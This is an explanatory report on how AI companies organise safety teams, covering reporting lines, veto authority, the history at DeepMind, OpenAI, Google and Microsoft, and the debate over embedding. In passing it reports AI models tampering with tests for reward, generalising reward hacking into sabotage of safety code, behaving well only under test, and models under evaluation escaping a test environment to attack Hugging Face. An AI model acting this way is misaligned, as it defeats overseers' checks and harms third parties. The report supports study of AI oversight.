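# Safety teams inside AI companies: their organization, authority and independence

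## What safety teams in AI companies do, and how they arose

Safety teams in AI companies study, test for and limit the harm that their employer's models could do. The oldest date from the mid-2010s, when OpenAI and DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, each assigned a few researchers to work out how AI systems go wrong. The largest companies now have several such teams, whose work ranges from mathematics to closing fraudsters' accounts. People inside and outside the industry disagree about what the teams need to be useful. Some want a separate team with the power to stop a launch, others want safety staff to work within the research and product groups, and still others think no company can check itself, however it organizes its staff.

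This report covers frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The everyday term is imprecise, but California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, some duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which must publish a safety framework every year. A safety framework is a company's rules on which capabilities require which protections, and on who decides.

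### One model from training to operation

Different people do safety work at each stage of a model's life. In pre-training, the first stage of training, engineers run enormous amounts of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, until it predicts the next word well. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate scoring model learns to predict which answer people would pick, and the developer trains the language model to earn high scores from it. Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, design this feedback and then look for signs that the model has learned something they didn't intend. Other staff may remove dangerous material, such as laboratory protocols for pathogens, from the training text. Security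 staff guard the weights, because anyone who copies them has the model without the protections the company places around it.

The company's own engineers usually get the model next, before any customer does. They use it to write code and run experiments, sometimes with wide access to the company's machines. Safety staff test what the model can do, log how it uses its access and restrict its permissions. Rules that start at launch don't cover this stage. California covers it for the developers it regulates by defining catastrophic risk to include the risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". The Future of Privacy Forum points out that large developers' frameworks must also cover internal use.

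Before a company launches a model, meaning releases it to customers or the public, it does preparedness work: it tests the model for capabilities that could cause catastrophe and sets the protections they require. (OpenAI later used "preparedness" as the name of a team.) Testers might check whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or could break into a computer network unaided. They compare the results with the thresholds in the safety framework to determine which protections are needed. The company can train the model to refuse, filter requests and answers, or limit the riskiest functions to customers it knows. Most disputes in this field are about the next step, when someone decides whether to launch under pressure from a planned release date, a competitor's product and the revenue at stake.

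Once the model is in service, trust and safety staff do much of the safety work. They look for fraud, abuse and attempts to bypass the filters, and they close accounts. The company can still tighten the filters or withdraw the model if customers use it through the company's servers, but not if it has published the weights, because the copies are on machines it does not control.

### Why "the safety team" is seldom one team

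The people who do safety work come from different professions and produce different things. They also interfere with the work of different colleagues, which explains much about how companies treat them.

| Kind of staff | What they produce | Whom they can inconvenience |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Training methods, tests for unintended goals, papers | Few people directly; they compete with other researchers for computing power |
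| Preparedness | Tests of dangerous capabilities, and a judgement on the protections a model needs | The executives and product managers who want to keep a launch date |
| Trust and safety (Anthropic calls its version safeguards) | Usage rules, filters, account closures | Customers, and the sales staff who lose them |
| Security | Controls on access to weights, code and machines | The company's own researchers and engineers |
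| Policy and governance | The safety framework, public reports, positions on legislation | Executives, who have to live with what the company has promised in print |

Part of the division between safety teams goes back to two different worries. Dario Amodei, who ran OpenAI's first safety team and later co-founded Anthropic, described both in an interview, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017). One was that developers would specify a system's goals badly, or that the system would be unreliable, as early self-driving cars were. The other was that a disturbed individual, an organization or a state would use a perfectly obedient system to do harm. Alignment research addresses accidents, while trust and safety and security mostly address misuse. Preparedness has to deal with both, since a model that can attack a network is dangerous whether a criminal directs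 it or it acts without instructions.

Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023 by merging DeepMind with its own Google Brain laboratory, divides safety work among many groups. Its page *Responsibility & Safety* lists separate teams for technical safety, ethics, governance, security and public engagement. The company also has an AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, to guard against extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. A claim that a company has doubled or dissolved its safety team is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these groups changed.

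### Reporting lines and grades of authority

A safety team's influence on decisions depends on who manages it and what it can do when it objects. The chain of managers above a team, called its reporting line, controls its budget, its priorities and its members' careers. A preparedness team that ultimately reports to the head of product works for the person who most wants the launch. A team is structurally independent if the people who judge a model's safety do not depend for pay, budget or promotion on those who gain from its launch. Few employees can be fully independent in this sense, because many hold shares in the company, and a successful launch makes those shares worth more.

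What a team may do when it objects comes in four grades:

- **Advise.** The team gives its opinion, and the person who decides may ignore it.
- **Escalate.** The team may take its objection past that person to someone more senior, such as the chief executive or a committee of the board, who has to deal with it.
- **Delay.** The launch waits until the team has finished its tests or has had an answer to its objection. Someone more senior can end the wait.
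- **Veto.** The team can stop the launch, and nobody can overrule it.

Authority and independence vary separately. An unpaid outside panel can be wholly independent but have no right beyond giving advice, while a safety chief with a written veto can be dismissed soon after using it. Teams can also have informal power, which is harder to see from outside. A team with no formal rights can delay a launch if the chief executive trusts its head, but it loses that power when the trust is gone. The safety bodies that companies set up between 2014 and 2022 relied heavily on informal power.

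### DeepMind's ethics board

The first of these bodies, at least on paper, was an ethics board that Google agreed to create when it bought DeepMind. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) broke the news on January 26, 2014. Neither company had mentioned the board when they announced the deal. Co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had been the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for it, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company.

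The promise seems to have influenced the sale. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, said that to the best of his knowledge Google's bid was not the highest financially. DeepMind accepted it partly because Google had promised a neutral board to "oversee and consult" on its operations. The companies did not publish the board's terms, so it is unclear whether the board could only advise or had something close to a veto, as "oversee" might suggest.

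Three years later, nobody outside the company could say whether the board had done anything. In January 2017 The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised*, the article in which Tallinn gave his account, reported that DeepMind had always refused to name the members or say what they discussed. The most DeepMind had disclosed came a year earlier, when its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that the company had convened the board, that it was internal and confidential, and that so far its purpose was largely to educate its own members. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the silence, arguing that a board for long-term questions should put doing its work well ahead of doing it quickly. That was a fair point in 2017, when DeepMind's best-known system played Go, but it does not explain why the members' names had to stay secret.

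DeepMind was more open about its work with British hospitals, for which it set up a second board. The members were unpaid, signed no contract and could speak freely in public. They planned to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement. This health panel was more independent than almost anything the industry has built since, but it had influence essentially only through publicity. It ended after Google moved DeepMind's health team into a new Google division in 2018.

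In October 2017 DeepMind added a research unit on the social effects of AI. *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017) introduced the unit and argued that technologists must take responsibility for how their work affects society. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) reported that the unit was separate from the original board, whose members were still unknown.

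DeepMind's managers, meanwhile, wanted something stronger than a board. They negotiated with Google over a partial spin-out or a legal structure like those non-profit groups use, either of which would have changed whom DeepMind reported to. Google ended the talks in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (Singh, 2021). Google had paid more than $500 million for the laboratory and was still covering its losses, so it had little financial reason to give up control. An ethics board would review DeepMind's work instead, but most of its members were Google executives, who depended on the company for their pay and careers whatever rights the board held.

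### The first technical safety groups

The research teams began separately from the boards and with much more modest aims. OpenAI started at the end of 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Amodei joined the following summer, and OpenAI introduced him as a main co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about accidents in machine-learning systems. He told Wiblin that by July 2017 OpenAI had about 55 staff and its safety team consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks. They did technical research and a little work on how AI laboratories might cooperate with each other and with governments.

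The team had no authority over launches and did not ask for any, and OpenAI had few products to launch. Amodei said that none of his work was meant to slow AI down, and that if anything it might speed progress up a little. He compared it to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible whether or not the house ever burns. He said colleagues broadly supported the work, though their views varied widely on whether anyone could usefully do it so early. A team like this can work for years without coming into conflict with others in the company.

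DeepMind's group is harder to date. Business Insider could not establish when it had begun when the company hired Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega into it. *Alphabet's DeepMind Is Using Games to Discover If Artificial Intelligence Can Break* (Meyer, 2017) describes one of the group's early products for a general audience, a set of simple games that tested whether AI systems learn to cheat. In each game, a software agent moved around a small grid and collected points. The researchers kept a second score, hidden from the agent, for what they wanted it to do, such as reach the goal without breaking anything. The standard agents of the time found many loopholes, which let them do well on the visible score and badly on the hidden one.

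Researchers from the two laboratories also worked together. In 2017 Christiano, Leike, Amodei, Legg and two colleagues published the paper on learning from human preferences that led to RLHF as companies use it now. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) credits Christiano with foundational work on the method. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and joined its safety and security committee in 2026. RLHF was extremely good for business because it made language models pleasant to use. It is the clearest early case of safety research that a company had a strong commercial reason to fund.

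In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but at first withheld the full version because it feared misuse. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists the decision because it set off a debate about disclosure. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November. The company's leadership made the decision to withhold it. The case shows that a laboratory could delay a release when its leaders agreed with its safety researchers, but not what would have happened if they had disagreed.

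### Google's Ethical AI team and Timnit Gebru

In spring 2019, Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise on its AI work, with four meetings planned for the year. The members had no power to stop anything. People immediately protested the choice of some members, and Google cancelled the council just over a week after announcing it, as Piper (2019) reported in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*.

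Google's research division already had an Ethical AI team, led by Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru. It studied harms that AI systems were already causing, such as biased image recognition, and worked mainly by publishing papers. In autumn 2020 Gebru, Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, which Google was already using in its search engine. They argued that the models used a great deal of energy, absorbed prejudice from text collections too large for anyone to inspect, and wrote fluently enough to mislead readers about how much the models understood.

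Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper, and wrote that if Google refused, she would agree on a date to leave. In early December Google ended her employment immediately. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the company had accepted her resignation, and that the paper had reached reviewers too late and ignored relevant recent work. Gebru said she had never resigned and that Google had fired her. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest. In February 2021 the company placed its responsible-AI researchers under a vice president, Marian Croak, and then fired Mitchell, saying she had broken its rules on confidential files.

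Corporate laboratories commonly review papers before publication, and Dean's complaint about timing may have been partly justified, though members of the team answered that Google often approved papers on equally short notice. The two sides still disagree about how the job ended. The Ethical AI team's authority is less disputed. It could advise through its research but had no right to delay a product. The only formal power to block work in this case belonged to research managers, who could stop the team's papers.

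### Microsoft's committees and offices

Microsoft divided the work among several bodies and gave one of them some formal procedures. In 2017 it created Aether, a committee of researchers, engineers and lawyers that advised senior leaders on hard cases. Eric Horvitz, who helped to lead it, said in 2018 that Microsoft had given up significant sales on the committee's recommendations. If so, the committee's advice had considerable influence, but only because senior leaders chose to follow it.

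Microsoft added an Office of Responsible AI in 2019. The office wrote company-wide rules and reviewed "sensitive uses", which included systems affecting people's legal rights, jobs or physical safety. Product teams had to report such projects, so the office could escalate a case and in practice delay the project during the review. Senior executives had final authority. In June 2022 the company published a new version of its rules and said it would retire tools meant to read people's emotions from their faces.

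A separate Microsoft team, Ethics and Society, helped product designers put the rules into practice. It had about 30 members in 2020, but in October 2022 Microsoft moved most of them to other groups and left about seven. According to a recording that the newsletter Platformer later obtained, an executive told the team that the company's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept the rule-writers and reviewers in its Office of Responsible AI but had far fewer people working alongside designers.

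### The departures from OpenAI, and the months before ChatGPT

OpenAI had its own split two years earlier, centred on Amodei, whose role had by then grown well beyond leading a safety team. He was promoted in 2018 to direct research, and he led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. His influence on safety came from managing the people who built the models.

The New Yorker reported in April 2026, in an account quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, that Amodei gave OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a ranked list of safety demands in 2019, while the company was negotiating an investment from Microsoft. His first demand was to preserve the "merge and assist" clause of OpenAI's charter, under which the company would stop competing with a safety-minded rival that came close to AGI first, and help it instead. Altman agreed. In June, with the deal about to close, Amodei found a provision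 that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. When Altman denied that the provision existed, Amodei read it out to him. According to Tech Brew, the magazine had over 200 pages of Amodei's notes. The dialogue should be treated with some caution, because Altman says he does not remember the exchange and Amodei now runs a competitor. Still, the sequence shows that a vice president could get a safety promise from the chief executive but had no means of enforcing it.

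In December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues for a project that would probably do less product development and more research. Altman wished them well, and the statement mentioned no quarrel. Amodei and others who left around this time, including his sister Daniela, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Tom Brown, founded Anthropic in 2021. Christiano also left OpenAI and started a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. Within a few months OpenAI had lost much of the group that began its safety research, although it had not closed a team.

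In the same announcement, OpenAI made Mira Murati senior vice president of research, product and partnerships, to integrate research, product and safety more closely. Altman called making AI safer "a key part of Mira's new role". One executive was now responsible for both the products and their safety. This arrangement can work well if the executive cares about both, and it brings safety staff close to the engineers whose work they need to change, but it leaves them without structural independence from the product side.

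Alignment research continued at OpenAI under this arrangement. Leike arrived from DeepMind in 2021 to lead it, and in January 2022 the company released InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models retrained with human feedback. People who compared the answers preferred a retrained model with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI made the retrained models the default for its customers. Because the alignment researchers had improved the product, the commercial staff had no reason to resist them.

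In the autumn of 2022, the leading AI companies were still fairly careful about what they released. Anthropic had trained a chatbot, Claude, but kept it from the public. Google let people try its conversational model, LaMDA, only in a narrow test application. This restraint was company policy, so executives could drop it when a competitor moved. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. According to the *Book review* of Mallaby's history, it did so rather hastily, after a false rumor that Anthropic was about to release a similar product.

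## The case for a separate safety team that can stop a launch

The rumor that hurried ChatGPT to market was false, and the people who acted on it had a lot to gain from being first. Supporters of a separate safety team think launch decisions often go wrong like this. Nobody has to lie or mean harm. It is enough that everyone who judges the risk would like it to be small. The argument runs as follows:

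1. People who gain from a launch tend to underestimate its risk.
2. Reviewers whose pay, budget or promotion depends on those people learn to agree with them, or leave.
3. Reviewers therefore need their own budget, a way to reach the board without going through management, and the right to stop the launch.

The best-known complaint behind this view came from Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which researched how to control AI more capable than people. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his resignation that May. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike was describing the company's priorities, and his complaint doesn't by itself show that a different reporting line would have changed them.

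### Why people who gain from a launch misjudge it

Jonas Schuett is a lawyer at the research institute GovAI who advises AI companies. (His employer now lists his papers under the surname Freund.) In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), he points out that the people who build a model often also test it during training. They have strong reasons to finish quickly, so they might, "consciously or not", play down or ignore a worrying result.

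The temptation grows when a company has promised to pause if the result is bad. Several companies' safety frameworks have included commitments to pause if their protections were too weak for a model's capabilities, though Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment in 2026. A pause is extremely expensive, and Schuett expects the staff involved to lean towards finding the protections adequate, and perhaps to complete the required checks without asking whether the protections work. Senior managers have a similar problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI companies, judges that their incentives probably favor short-term revenue growth over long-term safety.

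Companies have some selfish reasons for caution. Schuett notes that Alphabet's share price fell 9%, or about $100 billion, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But investors saw those mistakes at once and could blame Google for them. A company has much less to lose from harm that is rare, delayed or suffered by third parties, which is the kind preparedness teams look for. Schuett argues from incentives and does not measure how differently product staff and independent staff would rate the same model, so the size of the bias is unknown.

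### How a dependent reviewer comes to agree

Schuett imagines an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power. The research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Most pressure is presumably milder. A reviewer may need computing time from the manager whose launch is under review, or may be reluctant to raise another alarm after a false one.

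A team can also become more agreeable without anyone changing their mind. If the most worried people leave first, those who stay will object less, and a manager who only counts objections could easily mistake the drop for progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of AGI and only about 16 remained. He described those who left as "individually giving up". His figures are one former employee's estimate, and people leave companies for many reasons.

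The board also gets less reliable information than executives do. Non-executive directors work part-time and rely on what executives tell them, and Schuett warns that executives may say what they think the board wants to hear. He therefore wants internal audit, a unit that checks the company's risk controls and reports directly to the board. His argument supports giving a safety team an independent budget and direct access to the board. But he does not propose that auditors should stop launches themselves, so people who want a safety team to have a veto are going further than he does.

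When Schuett wrote, the leading developers did not seem to have a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit unit. Some have since filled part of the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published frameworks of twelve companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI scored 90% for a board committee that oversees safety decisions, and Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who approves launches and oversees its framework. But none of the twelve had an established central function coordinating all its AI risk management, and seven scored 10% or less for having anyone who could challenge management. It was often unclear who held a veto. The grades cover only what companies have published, and a company's practice may be better or worse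 than its documents.

### OpenAI's merger of safety into research

In July 2026 OpenAI moved the other way. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) quotes the memo, in which Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

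Critics argued in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* that a safety team inside research is less independent than one with its own reporting line, and less able to delay or stop a product. An unsigned newsletter, aidatumpoint, objected in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* that Chen had blamed the problem on speed, then changed the organization chart instead of the speed. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the same week, while acknowledging that it showed more worrying misaligned behavior than earlier models.

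The newsletter overstates what Chen wrote in the memo. He did not say that safety staff could no longer slow a launch, and he told Wired that the merger would involve them earlier and more directly in launch decisions. Neither the newsletter nor The Next Web names a launch that the old arrangement would have stopped but the new one allowed. The critics have a stronger case about who settles disagreements. Glaese and Chen are now responsible for both research progress and safety. When these goals conflict, the two can decide between themselves, and the board may not hear of it unless its safety committee asks.

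### What independence is worth: an invented example

Suppose two reviewers examine every model before launch, and either can stop it. Each misses 20% of unsafe models. An unsafe model passes only when both miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time if they judge independently.

Now suppose the second reviewer works for the first and copies her verdict half the time. When she misses a problem, he misses it whenever he copies her and 20% of the time otherwise, or 60% of the time overall. So 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of unsafe models pass, three times as many as before.

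Each reviewer also wrongly stops a safe model 10% of the time. Two independent reviewers both pass a safe model 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so they wrongly stop it the other 19%. If the second reviewer sometimes copies the first, the figure is only 14.5%, because the second reviewer adds fewer new mistakes. Independent review therefore delays more safe launches, even though it reduces misses.

Weak authority does the same damage as copying. Suppose the second reviewer judges independently but can only advise, and the executive in charge accepts half of his valid objections and half of his mistaken ones. The results are again 12% and 14.5%.

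| Arrangement | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, who can stop the launch | 20% | 10% |
| A second who copies half the time and can only advise | 16% | 12.25% |
| A second who copies half the time but can stop the launch | 12% | 14.5% |
| A second who is independent but can only advise | 12% | 14.5% |
| A second who is independent and can stop the launch | 4% | 19% |

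Advice from a safety team might be better than a veto if the executive receiving it could tell good objections from bad ones. But the executive usually wants the launch, and the case for a separate team starts from the claim that people who want a launch judge its risk badly.

Whether the delay is worth it depends on how bad an unsafe launch would be. Suppose 50 models in 1,000 are unsafe. One reviewer lets 10 of them through, and two independent reviewers let through 2. The pair also wrongly stops about 86 more safe models, roughly eleven for each additional unsafe launch it prevents. That is worthwhile if the unsafe model could help someone start an epidemic, but probably not if the worst it could do is embarrass the company. The case for a veto is therefore much stronger for catastrophic risks than for everyday product faults. It also weakens if the reviewers take blame for every miss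 but none for delay, since this gives them a personal reason to stop too many launches.

The 4% also assumes that the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, which a separate reporting line cannot guarantee. Schuett lists other reasons why tests fail: the company may never test for a capability, laboratory results may not carry over to real use, and a model may behave well only because it is being tested. Two reviewers who read the same flawed test report will make the same mistake, even if their pay is independent, so a separate team also needs its own tests. For example, Schuett mentions having a separate team examine the finished model with prompts that its developers have not seen.

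### Would a separate team know enough?

A team outside research may hear about problems late or not at all. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) makes this point about OpenAI's Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, which OpenAI denies. The people who write a central team's assessments are not those closest to the models, and staff can end up filing warnings with the team that nobody acts on. Schuett also sees a divide between product and safety staff at some developers and expects some senior people to resist anyone who might find flaws in their work.

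Supporters can answer that independence depends on who pays and promotes the reviewers, so a company could let them attend research meetings, interview staff and read every test result while someone outside research decides their careers. Even a badly informed reviewer can be useful. In the example, an independent second reviewer could miss 60% of unsafe models and still do as well as the well-informed one who copies half the time. If the well-informed reviewer copied only a tenth of the time, the independent one could miss no more than 28% and still do as well. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how often dependent reviewers give in, which the example does not measure. The example also leaves out the chance to fix a model before anyone has to decide whether to stop it, which may be the main advantage of working closely with researchers.

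### Would leaders go around it?

A company can ignore a review body that only gives advice. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group studies test results and recommends next steps. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on whether they have people who challenge management. OpenAI tied for the highest score but received only 50%, because its framework allows its leaders to decide without the group.

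A company could require the safety team's signature for every launch and let only the board overrule the team or dismiss its head. Since the board could overrule it, the team would have the right to delay a launch rather than veto it, but an executive could not quietly approve one alone. Informal pressure is harder to prevent. Schuett says that senior managers often find ways to influence even internal auditors, and he recommends outside assessors as a complement.

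The value of a written right to stop a launch also depends on who holds it, since a successor may be less willing to use it. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI lost Heidecke, ethics head Chloé Bakalar, former head of mission alignment Joshua Achiam, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

A team that can stop only launches would also act too late to prevent some dangers. In the same summer, models that OpenAI was still evaluating broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A team that could block the release but not the test would have had no formal power to prevent this. Supporters would have to extend the team's authority to testing and internal use, where it would interrupt researchers far more often.

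OpenAI slowed its next model that August after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached a critical threshold. If the Financial Times was right about the Preparedness team, OpenAI did this without a separate team of that kind. The company has not said who made the decision, so the episode is weak evidence for either side.

### Would everyone else stop worrying?

Engineers may check less carefully for danger if they know that another team will also check. In the example, if the first reviewer relaxes and misses 40% of unsafe models instead of 20%, two independent reviewers together let through 8% instead of 4%. If she stops checking, they let through 20%, the same share as when the company had only one reviewer.

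Established risk management partly addresses the concern that a separate safety team will make other staff feel less responsible. In the Three Lines Model, common in finance, the people who make and sell a product remain ultimately responsible for its risks, while separate risk staff help and challenge them and internal auditors check the whole arrangement. Microsoft's framework assigns risk decisions to named senior executives, and Stelling and colleagues gave it the highest score of the twelve companies on risk ownership for this reason. A company could also require a product head to argue in writing that a model is safe before the safety team examines it, and count a failed argument against the product head. Spreading safety work across many teams does not guarantee that more people will feel responsible. As The Next Web notes, regulators, reporters and employees could at least hold a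 named team to account for its decision.

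## The case for safety work inside research and product teams

Supporters of embedding would put safety staff inside the research and product teams, where they can change a model while changes are still easy to make. A named safety team is easy to hold to account, but it may not do much good if it doesn't see a model until the model is nearly finished.

Mark Chen made this case when he put OpenAI's safety teams under a research executive in July 2026, citing faster training and shorter release cycles. With less time between models, a handover between teams takes up more of the schedule, and the researchers may be training something else by the time a second team has read a test result. Chen also wanted safety staff to shape decisions about models and products, not only about launches, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). He had already made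 a similar argument about research in general, telling the Financial Times that combining research with real-world deployment speeds up feedback and makes the science more rigorous, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026).

These are reasons for safety staff and researchers to work closely together, but Chen did not explain why they also needed the same boss. Supporters of embedding might answer that safety staff from another department see only what researchers think to show them, and that researchers will stop inviting them when busy.

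### Changing a model before it is finished

Training determines much of a model's behavior long before anyone writes a launch report. Suppose researchers are teaching a model to write code and reward it whenever the code passes a set of tests. The model may learn to tamper with the tests, since that earns the same reward as solving the problem. A safety researcher who reads the training logs that week can ask for a better reward. A reviewer who gets the finished model months later may miss the cheating, and if she finds it, she has to choose between adding filters, warning customers and an expensive retraining.

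In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks the company used for its real models. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging code meant for safety research. Later training with human feedback made it behave well in ordinary conversation but not when it carried out tasks on its own. A small change during the original training worked much better. When the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated but mostly did not pick up the other bad behavior. Only someone who could edit the training setup could have made that change. Because the researchers had set the model up to cheat, the experiment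 doesn't measure how often this happens by accident.

Embedded staff are also likely to see failures first, because odd transcripts and abandoned training runs are often left out of formal reports. Some failures, such as the attack on Hugging Face, happen before any launch review could start. And safety staff can't make most fixes themselves, because an engineer has to change the data or rerun the training. Engineers will probably do this more willingly for a colleague who has helped them fix bugs than for an inspector.

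A late veto is so expensive that people seldom want to use it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a suspected fault would do $10 billion of damage if it were real. A $1 million fix during training is worth making if the chance that the fault is real exceeds 0.01%. If stopping the launch costs $500 million, the chance has to exceed 5%. A reviewer who puts it at 1% would ask for the fix during training but let the launch go ahead. The company could tell a separate safety team to ignore the cost of delay, but executives would still care about that cost and might try to bypass the team.

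Unlike in the example, evidence from the earlier stage is often weaker than evidence from the later one, because a half-trained model may not yet have the capability that makes a fault dangerous. Early work therefore can't replace tests on the finished model.

People outside the research department can examine training too. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, and that they began assessing models in training and internal use. Apollo Research, one of the four, planned to have six people work inside the company for four months. The first claim on its list was that training had not given the models an incentive to work against their developers.

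### The precedent from software security

Software companies had a similar argument about security more than twenty years ago. Many of them wrote a program and asked specialists to attack it shortly before release, when there was little time to fix the design. The Next Web notes that many security organizations have since moved this work into the teams that build the systems and called the change an improvement, but the publication gives no evidence that it was.

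Microsoft is probably the best-known case. In January 2002, after several damaging worms, Bill Gates told employees to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted. The Windows division stopped most new work for about two months while thousands of developers took training and searched their own code for flaws. In 2004 Microsoft made a fuller version of this process, the Security Development Lifecycle, compulsory for its main products. Developers had to work out how an attacker might abuse a design before building it, avoid functions that often caused security flaws, and run automatic checks during development.

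By Microsoft's count, people disclosed 119 vulnerabilities in Windows XP and 66 in Windows Vista, which went through the new process, in their first years. This 45% drop partly depends on how hard outsiders looked, and many businesses put off adopting Vista. Microsoft also redesigned parts of Windows. Moving security work into development probably helped, but it's hard to say how much.

The popular claim that flaws become much harder to fix the later a company finds them has less support. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2017), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues examined 171 software projects and found that flaws discovered later did not consistently take longer to fix. This result may not apply to AI companies, because the projects followed an unusually disciplined process and retraining a large model is very different from correcting a line of code. Still, the argument for embedding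 relies on late fixes being much harder, and AI companies have published little evidence on whether they are.

Microsoft kept its central security group throughout. The group gave product teams an adviser and did a final security review before release. This precedent supports moving most safety work into development while keeping a central department for specialist advice and a final review.

Microsoft could also repair what it had missed in Windows through regular updates, but an update can't undo the harm from an AI model that has already helped someone make a weapon. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, thinks OpenAI relies too much on this kind of repair. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that looking for problems and then improving the guardrails "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's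 *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He added that the failures are growing as systems become more capable.

### Embedded staff with or without a central head

Embedded safety staff can still share a leader who hires specialists, sets common tests and moves people to wherever the danger is growing. OpenAI describes roughly this arrangement. When the company denied having disbanded its Preparedness team, a spokesperson told The Next Web that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

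Without a central head of safety, each research or product manager decides how much safety work the team needs. Managers decide quickly and can't blame another department for a poor decision. This arrangement can work well for faults that differ between products, since a voice feature that imitates real people has little in common with a coding agent that deletes files. It works badly for catastrophic capabilities, because few people know how to test for them. If four teams each hire one biologist, none of them has a colleague nearby who can check her work.

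The work can also disappear without anyone deciding to end it. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams. They had promoted the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. An outsider can't tell from the transfer whether they continued any of that work in their new teams.

### "Everyone's job is safety"

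Elon Musk, who founded xAI, rejects the idea of a separate safety department. In February 2026, former employees told The Verge that the company had neglected safety. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* repeats one claim, that "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company." Mowshowitz posted quotations from the article on X, and *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* includes Musk's reply to him. Musk wrote that "everyone's job is safety" and that "It's not some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders." As evidence, he cited two of his other companies, writing that "Tesla has no safety team and is the safest car" and "SpaceX has no safety team and has the safest rocket." He added that NASA trusts SpaceX's Dragon capsule most to fly astronauts.

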